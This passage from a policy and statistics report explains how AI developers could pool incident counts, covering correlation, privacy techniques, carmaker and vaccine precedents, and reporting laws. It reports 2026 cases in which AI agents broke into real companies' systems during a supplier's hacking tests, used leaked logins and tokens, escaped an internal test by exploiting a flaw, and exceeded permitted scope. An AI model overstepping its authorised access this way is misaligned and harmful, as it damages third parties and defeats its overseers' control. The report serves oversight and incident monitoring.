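All the calculations so far treat incidents at different companies as independent, but many in 2026 were not. One group of break-ins occurred in hacking tests run with the same outside firm, Irregular, and who found what in that group is fairly well documented.

Anthropic, whose four incidents all occurred in Irregular's tests, told the firm about the first three on 27 July. According to OpenAI (2026), Irregular notified it two days later that an OpenAI model had broken into a real website, and mentioned related incidents at other labs in the same testing environment. Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, reports that Meta confirmed in early August that Irregular was involved in its case. Google was the last of the four to disclose an incident. The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta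 in disclosing AI hacks* reports that Google's Gemini model broke into three companies' systems in May, during the same tests.

The four companies made their announcements over seven weeks. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, points out that the press had reported the incidents for months as separate breakouts. Separate breakouts would suggest that models were becoming more dangerous, but a faulty test environment shared by all four companies suggests that a supplier needed closer supervision.

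| What counts as one event | Number disclosed |
|---|---|
| A break-in, as each company counts its own | 9 (Anthropic 4, Google 3, OpenAI 1, Meta 1) |
| A developer affected | 4 |
| A supplier that left its tests connected to the internet | 1 |

If all nine break-ins had fallen in one quarter, two unrelated incidents would have brought the five developers' combined count to 11 and triggered the alarm.

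Irregular favours the lowest count. Its *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the disclosures to a single test scenario and calls them "not materially separate incidents". Irregular's engineers had invented a company name that matched a real internet domain, and some models attacked the real company. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, disagrees. He told The Record that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident" (*Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*).

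Woodward's objection seems right, given the details of the incidents. The name clash accounts for OpenAI's break-in, one of Google's and one of Anthropic's. In Google's other two, Gemini searched the web for the company's name, found login details belonging to other companies and used them to get into those companies' systems. Anthropic's other three seem to have started in still other ways. In one, the intended target had shut down, and in another, from January, the model had accidentally made its target unreachable. In all of these incidents, the model had an open internet connection. An analyst could therefore defend attributing them to one cause or to several, and should write down the rule before counting.

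Gomez and colleagues note that the EU's financial rules require firms to combine related computer incidents that share a root cause, so several small ones can together become serious enough to report. In a baseline, grouping instead lowers the count, because one fault is no longer counted as nine incidents. A shared record needs to keep both the individual break-ins and the cause that links them.

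### How much a shared cause takes away

Suppose three in ten of each developer's incidents come from faults that hit all five developers at once, such as a mistake by a common supplier. The correlation between any two developers' quarterly counts, ρ, is then 0.3. For m developers, the variance of the combined count is larger than it would be for independent counts by a factor called the design effect:

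design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ = 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2

The five developers provide about as much information as 2.3 independent ones (5 / 2.2). Each additional developer adds less, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, or 3.3.

As a result, an alarm set at 11 goes off falsely in about 7% of quarters instead of 1.4%. Raising the threshold to 14 reduces false alarms to 2%, but detecting a doubling then takes 4.8 quarters, about the same as with two independent developers. This is still faster than the seven quarters it takes with one developer.

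Nobody knows the real value of ρ for AI incidents, but there are reasons to expect it to be well above zero. A few firms test models for most of the leading developers. The Indian Express' *How do you safely test 'superhuman' AI models?* puts the staff of one such firm, Irregular, at roughly 45. Government testing also links developers. In an evaluation that the UK AI Security Institute started on 25 July, models from two developers went beyond the permitted scope 19 times, and OpenAI says its model was responsible for two of these. In one of the two, OpenAI's model used a login token that the other developer's agent had left in public view, so one company's incident made another's possible.

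### Finding the shared cause in the first place

This loss of information is not an argument against pooling, because the shared cause exists whether or not anyone pools the data. If each developer's count is one shared part plus one part of its own, and both follow the Poisson model, the developer's total follows the Poisson model too, so its record alone shows no sign of the shared cause. The extra variation appears only when the analyst combines the five records. The combined count then has a variance of 11 a quarter instead of the 5 expected under the Poisson model.

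The events of July show how much faster case details can work. Anthropic found its incidents by searching its own logs, but it couldn't have known from them that OpenAI had also been affected. Irregular worked for both companies, so it could check, and it contacted OpenAI two days after hearing from Anthropic. A shared record that named the supplier of each test would have let any participant make the same connection, including participants Irregular didn't work for.

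Outsiders had little chance of doing so. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* describes a ledger in which the security company Manifold Security lists 59 publicly reported incidents of agents taking harmful actions that their operators hadn't intended. Only 24% of the disclosures fully explained the root cause, and 12% gave the exact model and version. Irregular gave no total when it published its findings in August, and Google hadn't disclosed anything by then.

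A supplier can trace a fault only if it has kept the right records. The SC Media commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* suggests that buyers ask whether an evaluator could identify which customers' runs had used a faulty configuration if it discovered the fault three months later. It also warns against combining technically different failures. OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face happened in the same summer as the Irregular cases, but it belongs in a separate group because OpenAI's agents got out of an internal test by exploiting a software flaw.

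Shared faults could even help reveal differences between models. When several developers' models go through the same faulty test, they face the same dangerous conditions, so any difference in how often they break into real systems is more likely to come from the models themselves. Irregular says that incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. This is compatible with Anthropic's original search, in which six of 141,006 runs led to a break-in, or about 0.4 in 10,000. Comparing the models would require the number of runs and break-ins for each developer, which Irregular hasn't published.

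### What has to match

How closely the developers' records must agree depends on how the analyst combines them. A stratified comparison uses each developer as its own baseline. If B counts every unauthorised entry and A counts only those that caused harm, B's rate will be higher in both periods, so the difference cancels out. With partial pooling, however, this difference in counting would pull A's estimate up towards B's.

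| | To test for a change, with stratification | To compare developers or draw estimates together |
|---|---|---|
| Categories | Each developer's stay fixed, and all cover the same broad kind of failure | The same for everyone |
| Severity rule | Fixed at each developer | The same for everyone |
| Exposure | The same unit in both periods | The same unit for everyone, such as agent hours |
| Detection effort | Constant, or corrected with a known hit rate | Equal, or corrected with a known hit rate |

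Even the looser standard in the middle column excludes much of what developers publish today, such as one-off figures on mental-health risk and disempowerment.

Detection effort is probably the hardest of the four to match. If a developer searches only a quarter of its runs and finds no incidents, its exposure in the partial-pooling formula should be 0.25 instead of 1, which raises its estimate from 2 incidents a year to 4/1.25 = 3.2. If nobody records how much each developer searched, the formula will make developers look safer for having searched less.

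Stratification can't correct for detection that improves everywhere at once. If a well-publicised breach led all five developers to search harder, every count would rise, just as it would if agents everywhere had become more dangerous. This is a realistic worry, since Anthropic began its own search just after OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face. As with a single developer, the remedy is to run the new searches over old transcripts too.

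Reporting delays can also differ between developers. In Manifold's ledger, the median time from an agent's first harmful action to disclosure was 70 days. Anyone pooling the counts should wait for the slowest developer's reports or correct for each developer's delay separately, because a quarter with one company's reports missing will look safer than it was.

### Power plants and vaccines

Nuclear engineers have combined records across companies for decades because the failures that matter most to them are rare at any one plant. *Industry-Average Performance for Components and Initiating Events at U.S. Commercial Nuclear Power Plants* (Eide, Wierman and colleagues, 2007) pooled component failures mainly from 1998 to 2002. It estimated that an emergency diesel generator, which keeps a reactor's cooling running in a power cut, fails to start in a little under 0.5% of attempts.

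A plant that tests two such generators every month makes 24 attempts a year, so at that rate it would have one failure in about nine years. A hundred such plants would have about 11 a year, enough for a usable baseline. The pooled results are given as distributions with their own α and β, so a plant can combine them with its own record, using the gamma formula for failures per hour and a similar one for failures per attempt.

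Reactor failures can also share a cause. A maintenance error can disable both generators, and analysts who treated their failures as independent would greatly underestimate the danger. Analysts therefore record these common-cause failures separately. Because these failures are so rare, several countries exchange data on them through a project run by the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency.

Vaccine monitoring pools health records from several organisations. According to *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems*, the Vaccine Safety Datalink began in 1990 with four American health organisations and grew to ten, with over nine million members at any one time. Sundaram (2026) reports in *2026 Updates on Vaccine Safety for Viral Illnesses* that by May 2026 it had 13 organisations and electronic records on more than 12 million people a year.

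The Datalink has studied rare outcomes such as Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves. The syndrome affects one or two people in 100,000 each year. *Guillain-Barré Syndrome, Influenza Vaccination, and Antecedent Respiratory and Gastrointestinal Infections* used data from ten sites with over nine million members. If a third of those members had a flu vaccine, about five would develop the syndrome within six weeks by coincidence. An average site would see one such case every two years, so it could hardly tell whether a vaccine had doubled the risk. Together, the ten sites would be in the same position as the five developers with their five expected incidents a quarter.

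Larger numbers also make it possible to rule out rarer harms. Kaiser Permanente (2022), one of the participants, describes a COVID-19 vaccine analysis that covered 6.2 million vaccinated people. By the rule of three, a side effect that never appeared in that group would have a rate below about 1 in 2 million. A site with a tenth as many people could only show that the rate was below about 1 in 200,000.

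The Datalink has two advantages over AI developers. Its sites give the same vaccines, so a harmful one should raise the rate of adverse events at all of them, and doctors already use standard codes for diagnoses. AI developers each make their own models, so they are more like nuclear plants with similar but not identical equipment. Even with standard codes, the Datalink had to do a lot of work to make its records comparable. According to HCSRN's *Vaccine Safety Datalink*, a page from a network of health research centres, 11 of the 13 sites provide records under a common data model with a standard data dictionary, while the other two contribute expertise.

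Each site also keeps its own data in that common form, so researchers can run the same analysis at every site while protecting patients' privacy. AI developers could run the stratified comparison in much the same way. Each would use its own logs to calculate the excess of later incidents over the expected count and the variance of that excess. A coordinator could then calculate z from those two numbers alone. But nobody could have identified Irregular from those numbers. To find a common supplier, the developers would have to exchange details of individual cases.

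## Why developers hold back incident data, and ways to share it

Over seven weeks in the summer of 2026, four AI companies separately disclosed break-ins from one supplier's tests. All four take part in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members had agreed in March 2025 to share safety information. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities as covered by that agreement, but not a running count of incidents.

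The Forum argues that sharing soon loses its value if companies fear it will bring penalties, help their competitors or expose them to lawsuits. It speaks for the developers, who have an interest in lighter duties, but independent researchers describe much the same fears. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed incident reporting in nine American industries and found that people and companies commonly give legal uncertainty and fear of liability as reasons for not reporting. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, also cite damage to a company's reputation.

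### The developer that searches hardest looks worst

Suppose two developers each have ten incidents a year and use monitors that catch 60% of those in the runs they cover. One searches all its runs and records six incidents. The other searches a quarter of its runs and records 1.5 on average. If both publish their counts, the more careful developer looks four times as dangerous. METR's catalogue of agent incidents similarly makes Anthropic look more dangerous, since most of the public cases in it come from Anthropic's own reports.

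This is probably the most damaging obstacle to a baseline, because it discourages searching as well as sharing. A developer that has to publish whatever it finds can halve its count by searching half as many runs, and outsiders won't know unless it also publishes how much it searched. With that figure, readers can see that three incidents in half the runs imply the same rate as six in all of them, although headlines are more likely to report the count than the rate.

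A joint total protects developers better. If five developers have each recorded four incidents and one doubles its detection rate, its own count rises from four to eight, which looks alarming. The joint total rises from 20 to 24, an increase within the usual chance variation of about 4.5. The analyst still needs to know that detection improved, but the developer doesn't need to be named publicly.

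### Lawsuits, charges and regulators

Incident records could help someone sue a developer. Suppose an agent damages a customer's systems in September, and the developer has logged three similar incidents since April. The customer's lawyers could argue that the developer knew about the danger and kept selling the agent. Wei and Heim cite a survey in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to submit incident reports if the reports were protected from legal discovery, the process by which one side in a lawsuit obtains the other's documents. The survey is only indirect evidence about companies, but a company with a legal department may well be more cautious than a doctor.

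Most of this risk comes from keeping the log, though. Sharing a count adds fairly little, because lawyers who can obtain the log will learn far more from it than from a quarterly total. The bigger danger is that developers will write less down. Wei and Heim point to research suggesting that firms may deliberately keep fewer records if they expect those records to be used in court. If a developer recorded half as many of its incidents next year for this reason, its incident rate would appear to halve, and sharing the data could not recover the missing incidents.

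Criminal liability is harder to assess. The main US computer-crime statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. In the Irregular tests, engineers believed they were sending agents against simulated targets, so it's hard to say who intended to enter a real company's systems. It's also unclear how a court would treat the agent's own choices. A developer that had seen the same failure before and left it unfixed would presumably have a weaker defence.

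Regulators are a more immediate worry. If a developer shares figures showing three serious incidents but has reported only one to a regulator, the regulator may ask about the other two. The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies will share less if taking part in a voluntary exchange can trigger a duty to report. A developer that has broken a reporting law has little right to secrecy, but many incidents in a baseline will fall below any legal threshold for reporting. Legislators could bar the use of shared figures as evidence while keeping developers liable for the harm their systems cause.

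### Can competitors compare notes?

Of the obstacles to sharing incident data, competition law seems closest to a ban. Wei and Heim treat its effect on sharing safety information as something policymakers still need to clarify, and cite comments that Anthropic sent to a US agency in 2023.

US law prohibits competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, such as fixing prices. Exchanging information isn't automatically illegal, and courts generally weigh the harm to competition against the benefits. Competitors could learn almost nothing about each other's prices from a count of break-ins by agents. Exposure data is more sensitive, because the number of agent runs that customers pay for each quarter is close to a sales figure, and companies that can see each other's sales may find it easier to avoid competing.

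Acting jointly on shared information could be legally riskier for developers than sharing it. If five developers discovered that one supplier's faulty tests had caused incidents at all of them, they could easily defend warning one another. Agreeing to stop using that supplier, or to delay their next models, would be much closer to what the law forbids.

Old US antitrust guidance suggests what a cautious design looks like. In 1996 the antitrust agencies said they wouldn't normally challenge a survey of hospital prices or wages if an outside party ran it, the data were more than three months old, and each published figure combined data from at least five providers, with none contributing more than a quarter. The figures also couldn't reveal any one provider's prices or wages. Five developers of equal size that published their joint totals a few months late would fit that pattern, but a group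 in which one developer had 40% of the exposure would not. The agencies withdrew the guidance in 2023, so following it no longer gives companies any assurance.

Competition law therefore seems to limit how developers can share incident data rather than prohibit sharing. The Frontier Model Forum says it built its sharing arrangements to comply with antitrust law, and six competing companies have used them.

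### Secrets and private conversations

Developers have good reasons to protect a full case file, even if, as Gailmard and colleagues complain, companies use trade secrecy to keep regulators from seeing information they need. The transcript of a break-in could show how the developer builds its agents, which software flaw the agent exploited and which stolen passwords still work. Anyone who obtained it before the victim fixed the flaw could repeat the attack. Developers can partly address these risks by waiting until the flaw is fixed and sharing the file under a confidentiality agreement.

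Users' privacy matters most for chatbots, where the record of a serious incident may be someone's conversation about suicide. Laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restrict what a company can do with information about an identifiable person. They don't normally stop a company from reporting that it had four such incidents in a year, although a count could identify someone if the category were narrow enough. OpenAI and Anthropic have published rates for sensitive conversations without identifying any user.

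### How little a baseline needs

Most of these worries are about transcripts, which an investigator needs and a baseline doesn't. For each category of incident, the developer in the running example could send something like this every quarter:

| Item | Example | What a competitor could learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents, by the date they happened | 1 | The developer's safety record |
| Exposure | 250,000 agent runs | How much business it does |
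| Share of runs searched | 80% | How hard it looks |
| Estimated hit rate | 60% | How good its monitors are |
| Code for any outside supplier involved | 17 | Which incidents share a supplier |

None of this information reveals a user's words, a software flaw or a training method, so most confidentiality objections don't apply. It also gives a plaintiff less evidence, though even a count can show that a developer knew it had a problem.

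Sharing incident data can still damage a developer's reputation, and sharing exposure data still reveals its business volume. The stratified comparison can hide some of that volume because it uses only the share of each developer's runs that fell in the later period. A developer could report that 60% of its runs over two years came in the second year without saying how many there were. This would still reveal that its use grew by half, which it may not want competitors to know.

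Sending only the final results of each developer's calculation doesn't fully solve this either. The company whose runs fell from 9 million to 5 million in the second year, while its incidents fell from 9 to 5, would report an excess of zero. But if the press had already covered its 14 incidents, a coordinator could work out that the expected number for the second year was also 5. That would mean 5/14 of the company's runs took place in that year, so its use had fallen by 44%. Developers that want to hide such figures have to control who sees each company's numbers, or make sure that nobody does.

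### A third party that publishes only totals

The simplest arrangement is for developers to send their figures to an organisation they all trust. They first agree on a unit of exposure, on which totals the organisation may publish, and on common categories, which developers don't yet have, as Gomez and colleagues point out. Each developer then sends its figures every quarter. The organisation queries anything odd, groups incidents that share a supplier, corrects for search effort and runs the stratified test. It then publishes the combined results and privately tells each developer how its own rate compares with the group's.

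The private comparison gives developers a reason to join. If the only product were a public total, a developer could read it without contributing. Gailmard and colleagues suggest benchmarking reports and access to combined industry data as rewards for reporting.

Totals can still reveal individual counts. If only two developers take part, each can subtract its own count from the total to get the other's. With five, four would have to share their counts with each other to work out the fifth's, but public disclosures can also reveal it. By September 2026, four companies had disclosed nine break-ins in Irregular's tests. If a fifth developer had joined their pool and the published total had been 11, readers would have suspected the fifth developer of the other two.

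### How carmakers pool their data

Competing carmakers have used this kind of arrangement since 2018. The Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS) studies driver-assistance features such as automatic emergency braking. Its members are 11 carmakers and the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA. MITRE, a non-profit that works mainly for the government, collects and analyses the data.

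NHTSA's *PARTS* says that members join voluntarily and can leave at any time. The regulator has one vote, like every carmaker, and decisions need everyone's agreement. The US government pays for all of it. MITRE's *Partnering to Advance Traffic Safety* (2025) sets out who can see what:

| | A carmaker's raw data | Combined results | That carmaker's own benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| MITRE | Yes | Yes | Yes |
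| The carmaker itself | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Other carmakers | No | Yes | No |
| The US government | No | Yes | No |

PARTS also prevents combined results from identifying any one company. PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) explains that the study includes a vehicle type, such as small cars, only if at least three carmakers supply models of that type. If only two did, each could work out the other's results.

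For that study, nine of the 11 carmakers supplied the equipment lists of 98 million vehicles, which MITRE linked to police records of 21.2 million crashes in 16 states. An earlier PARTS study of the same vehicles and crashes, completed in January 2025, estimated that automatic emergency braking reduced front-to-rear crashes by 49%. The reduction was 46% for cars from model years 2015 to 2017 and 52% for those from 2021 to 2023, so the systems seem to have improved.

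The 2025 study also found that braking systems designed to detect pedestrians reduced frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and others outside vehicles by 9%. PARTS had not previously found a statistically significant effect from these systems, and according to NHTSA, the new study covered more than twice as many vehicle models as the previous one. An analyst using the formula for comparing two periods would need about 3,500 events to detect a 9% fall. PARTS used a different method, but that figure shows why even a large carmaker working alone can miss an effect of this size.

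The partnership has also pooled exposure data. For PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance System Crash Rate Assessment Using Vehicle-Specific Mileage Data* (2025), nine carmakers supplied mileage for 8.6 million vehicles. The study concludes that monthly or annual mileage is enough for some kinds of safety analysis, so carmakers needn't share sensitive records of individual trips for those analyses. Similarly, AI developers could supply quarterly totals of agent runs without describing what any customer's agents did.

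PARTS had an advantage that AI developers lack, because its crash data came from the police. The carmakers only had to report which features each car had and, for the mileage study, how far it had travelled. An AI developer's logs hold both the incidents and the exposure, so the developer would have to share the figures that could embarrass it.

The AI industry also has fewer large firms and far fewer serious events. The smallest group of crashes in the 2026 study, those with people outside vehicles, contained 7,447 crashes. A pool of five AI developers might have a single incident in some category in a year. The developer responsible would recognise it, the other four would know it came from a rival, and journalists would ask whose it was. If the pool published only categories with at least three contributing developers and several incidents, it would have to merge many categories, and a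 change in one type of failure could again hide a change in another.

### Adding up counts that nobody can see

Companies may not trust a third party to keep their data confidential. Help Net Security's *Which cybersecurity failures cost companies the most* reports that companies often refused to share data on their losses from cyberattacks because the third party might be hacked or might disclose the data by accident. A court might also order the third party to hand over the data.

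Secure multiparty computation lets developers pool their incident counts without showing them to anyone. A simple version splits each count into random pieces. Suppose developers A, B and C have 2, 5 and 4 incidents. Each developer picks two random numbers from 0 to 99, then chooses a third so that the last two digits of the sum equal its count. It keeps one of the three numbers and sends one to each of the other developers.

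| | Piece held by A | Piece held by B | Piece held by C | Sum of the pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's count (2) | 37 | 81 | 84 | 202 |
| B's count (5) | 60 | 12 | 33 | 105 |
| C's count (4) | 9 | 48 | 47 | 104 |
| Last two digits of the column's sum | 6 | 41 | 64 | 111 |

Each developer adds up the pieces it holds and announces only the last two digits of the sum, which are 6, 41 and 64. These add up to 111, whose last two digits, 11, are the joint total. B received 81 from A, but A was equally likely to send 81 whatever its count was, so B learns nothing about A's count from that piece.

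*SCRAM* (de Castro, Lo and colleagues, 2020) describes a system of this kind that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) built for companies' losses from cyberattacks. It uses homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Each company encrypts its figures and sends them in. The system then computes an encrypted result, which can be decrypted only with every participant's help.

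MIT News' *Helping companies prioritize cybersecurity investments* reports that the researchers could identify which security failures cost the companies most. The top three, which included failures to prevent malware attacks, each caused total losses of more than $1 million. In *Secure Multiparty Computation for Cooperative Cyber Risk Assessment*, Hogan, Luther and colleagues consider using secure multiparty computation for the related problem of deciding which software updates are most urgent. Estimates of urgency, like incident baselines, improve with more data.

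When the figures are kept secret, nobody can look them over for mistakes. If a developer typed 40 instead of 4, a third party who saw the figures would probably ask about it, but a blind calculation would turn a total of 20 into 56 unless the participants had built in a check beforehand. Real data need a lot of checking and cleaning. Before the PARTS analysts could use the carmakers' mileage data, they had to standardise field names and date formats, convert kilometres to miles and remove impossible readings. Also, if the result can be unlocked only with every participant's cooperation, any one of them can block a total it doesn't like.

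Even when encryption hides the figures each developer submits, the combined result can reveal information about them. Suppose a pool publishes that it had three incidents in total and that three developers had at least one. Readers can then work out that those three had one each and the others had none. In *Advancing SCRAM*, Magrefty used linear programming, a method for finding which values are consistent with a set of constraints, to show that SCRAM's combined results could reveal sensitive information about individual participants.

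### Adding noise to the total

Differential privacy limits what a published figure can reveal by adding random noise to it. The definition compares two records, D and D′, that are identical except that one contains an extra incident. A method is differentially private at level ε if, for every set of possible results S,

P(result from D is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(result from D′ is in S)

and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. A smaller ε gives more privacy. At ε = 1, the presence of one incident can make any result at most 2.7 times as likely. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that a particular incident had happened could be at most 73% sure after seeing the total.

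To achieve this for a count, the analyst adds noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls away equally on both sides. The density of noise of size x, and its standard deviation, are

density = (ε/2) × e^(−ε|x|), standard deviation = √2 / ε

At ε = 1, the added noise has a standard deviation of 1.4. For five developers with an expected total of 20 incidents, chance alone already gives the total a standard deviation of about 4.5. Variances add, so the published total has a standard deviation of √(20 + 2), or about 4.7. The noise therefore widens the margin of error by only 5%.

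But this noise hides only one incident, and a developer is more likely to want to hide its whole count. If a developer contributes four incidents, including them can make a published result up to e⁴, or about 55, times as likely. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that the developer had contributed them could then become 98% sure. To hide any count up to ten at ε = 1, the analyst has to make the noise ten times as large.

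| What the noise hides | Standard deviation of the noise | Standard deviation of the published total | As a share of the expected 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 4.5 | 22% |
| One incident | 1.4 | 4.7 | 23% |
| One developer's whole count, up to 10 | 14.1 | 14.8 | 74% |

If a developer expects four incidents a year, chance typically moves the count by about two, or 50%. Adding enough noise to hide a company's entire contribution would therefore make the pooled total less precise than each developer's own record. With 100 such developers, the pooled total would vary by only 6% even with the same noise, but there aren't 100 frontier developers.

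Magrefty also found existing privacy methods inadequate for small datasets and proposed two alternatives. One sorts similar values into clusters and publishes summary statistics for each cluster. The other turns each company's number into yes-or-no questions, such as whether it had more than three incidents. It then uses randomised response, in which participants give a false answer with a known probability, so the analyst can correct the overall result without knowing which answers were false.

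Magrefty designed these techniques to keep as much useful information as possible, but the basic form of randomised response is also inaccurate with so few firms. If each of five developers gives a false answer a quarter of the time, the corrected estimate of how many would truthfully say yes is typically off by about two.

Late discoveries can also weaken the privacy that noise provides. Anthropic found its January incident in August, so a pool would have to revise its first-quarter total. If the pool drew new noise for each revision, readers could average the versions and cancel much of the noise. If the true total stayed the same, averaging ten versions would reduce the standard deviation of the noise from 1.4 to about 0.45. Reusing the original noise would prevent this, but the difference between two versions would then show exactly how many incidents the pool had added.

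A pool of five developers can use noise to protect single incidents, but it needs rules to protect each company's record. It could give the totals only to its members, publish them after a delay and restrict what members may do with them. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement already limits members to using what they receive for listed purposes, such as improving safeguards or planning for incidents. Such a rule can forbid a competitor from using the incidents in a sales pitch, but it can't stop the competitor from working out whose they were.

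## Which reporting channels could supply pooled data

By December 2026, developers could report incidents to the EU, California, several US federal bodies and an industry forum, and New York's reporting law was a few weeks from taking effect. Some of these channels received detailed accounts of individual incidents. But none routinely collected the number of agent runs in which an incident could have happened, or the share of those runs that the developer searched, so none could yet supply an incident rate.

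A reporting channel would have to meet six conditions to support a pooled baseline. Developers would need to use the same definition of an incident. They would also need to report near misses, because serious incidents are so rare, and to include training, testing and internal use, where the break-ins of 2026 happened. They would have to report their exposure and how thoroughly they searched for incidents. Analysts would need access to the totals.

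### Three laws and their thresholds

The EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act all require developers to report some incidents to a public authority. Sidhu and colleagues set out how each law defines these incidents, and the reporting deadlines for the EU and California. The governor of New York announced a 72-hour deadline when she signed the RAISE Act in December 2025.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
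|---|---|---|---|
| What developers must report | Incidents leading to a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment | Death or injury from loss of control of a model or from stolen or altered model weights; harm from a "catastrophic risk"; deception of the developer that materially increases such a risk | The same as in California |
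| Deadline | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for other harms | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Recipient | National authorities for high-risk systems; the EU's AI Office for the most capable general-purpose models | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or another suitable authority in 24-hour cases | DIGIT, a new state office |
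| In force | Since August 2025 for general-purpose models | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 |

The deadlines in the EU column come from the rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. For the most capable general-purpose models, the Act requires a report "without undue delay", and a voluntary Code of Practice gives the details. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, companies that sign the code agree to send a first report within 2 to 15 days, an update every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The reports must include a timeline, the chain of events, the model's role and the root cause.

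An analyst could use the timeline to date each event and the root cause to group incidents that share a supplier. Companies must keep the paperwork for at least five years. But the code doesn't require a count of runs, and the EU publishes no totals from these reports.

SB 53 has a much higher threshold for reporting. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The clauses on loss of control and stolen model weights require a death or bodily injury; property damage isn't enough, although some summaries of the law include it. Only the clause on deception covers events that haven't harmed anyone, and it excludes deception in tests designed to provoke it.

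From January 2027, the law requires the Office of Emergency Services to send the legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymised, combined information about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. Of the reports that these channels are committed to producing, this is the closest to a pooled total.

The report would still make a poor baseline, mainly because it will probably contain few incidents. If all developers together had one qualifying incident a year, confirming that the rate had doubled would take 23 years of reports before the change and another 23 after it. Combining the developers also prevents outsiders from comparing each one with its own past, so a shift of customers towards a riskier company could look like a rise across all developers. The report also groups incidents by when the office reviewed them, rather than when they happened. If a developer discovered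 in February 2027 that its agents had caused a death in March 2026, the incident would appear in the 2028 report.

New York's law has the same threshold, so it would add a second recipient for reports but hardly any new events. The governor's office said the new state office would also publish yearly reports. In their policy memo *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) object that the law defines its scope by the money and computing power spent on training a model. Many agents run on smaller models or on open ones that anyone can download, and the original developer of an open model can't see what happens to it. They also argue that the law gives some companies an incentive to avoid reporting, and that reports will be unreliable until there are standards for AI incidents.

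Pooling data across countries would be even harder. China requires AI providers to report incidents to the authorities, but the Future of Life Institute describes those rules as aimed at unlawful content rather than dangerous failures of advanced models.

### One breach under three laws

OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face in July 2026, which involved about 700 agents, shows that mandatory reporting depends heavily on where the threshold is set. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief published that September by the think tank GovAI, reports that Californian officials said the breach did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, and that OpenAI notified the EU authorities.

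The Californian result follows fairly directly from the wording of the law. The breach injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so it could qualify only under the deception clause. That clause would require the agents to have deceived OpenAI itself in a way that materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. The result in New York would presumably be the same, since its law uses the same definition.

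It is less clear whether EU rules required OpenAI to report. The Act's definition depends on serious harm, and OpenAI may have sent its notification as a precaution. However, the Code of Practice gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, including a cyberattack, which describes the Hugging Face case well. The Code covers a model's whole life cycle, so a breach during testing isn't automatically excluded. But GovAI recommends that both the EU and the US states extend their rules to training, evaluation and internal use, which suggests that current coverage is incomplete.

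So the year's best-known AI incident would be counted in the EU but not in California. California probably wouldn't count the nine break-ins that four companies disclosed from Irregular's tests either. Its annual report could therefore truthfully show no critical safety incidents in 2026, but that wouldn't be evidence that little had happened.

Strict reporting deadlines don't reduce delays much. California's 15-day deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident, and discovery is often the slow part. Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police went unnoticed for 72 days, so even with a 24-hour deadline the report would have come on about the 73rd day.

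### The federal government's demand

On 9 October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed that its agents had submitted visa applications to a live government website, the White House demanded that AI companies report such events. The demand came from the Super Intelligence Force, a group of federal officials that President Trump had set up five days earlier under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.) The Force regarded disclosure and repair as a national security obligation, according to an Axios report relayed in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). Its statement included the warning "A failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*), but named no penalties or means of enforcement.

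The demand doesn't seem to have created a legal duty. Delo's November commentary *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* points out that no federal law or regulation requires AI developers to report safety incidents, that bills to require it have stalled in Congress, and that the Force isn't a regulator. On 17 October, Clayton said mandatory reporting was still under consideration, in remarks covered by MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). Unreported incidents also limit the incident channel that the US and China agreed to open in September, because a government can't pass on incidents it hasn't heard about.

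The Force is designing a regular reporting process. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that it adopted its charter at its first formal meeting on 15 October. Hoefer adds that it put Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, in charge of how companies should report breaches, hacks and other incidents. Its recommendations are due within 120 days, which falls in February 2027. According to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, Michael told the group on 12 November about progress on national standards for incident reports. The administration had not published the standards by early December, so outsiders cannot judge whether they will include near misses or exposure.

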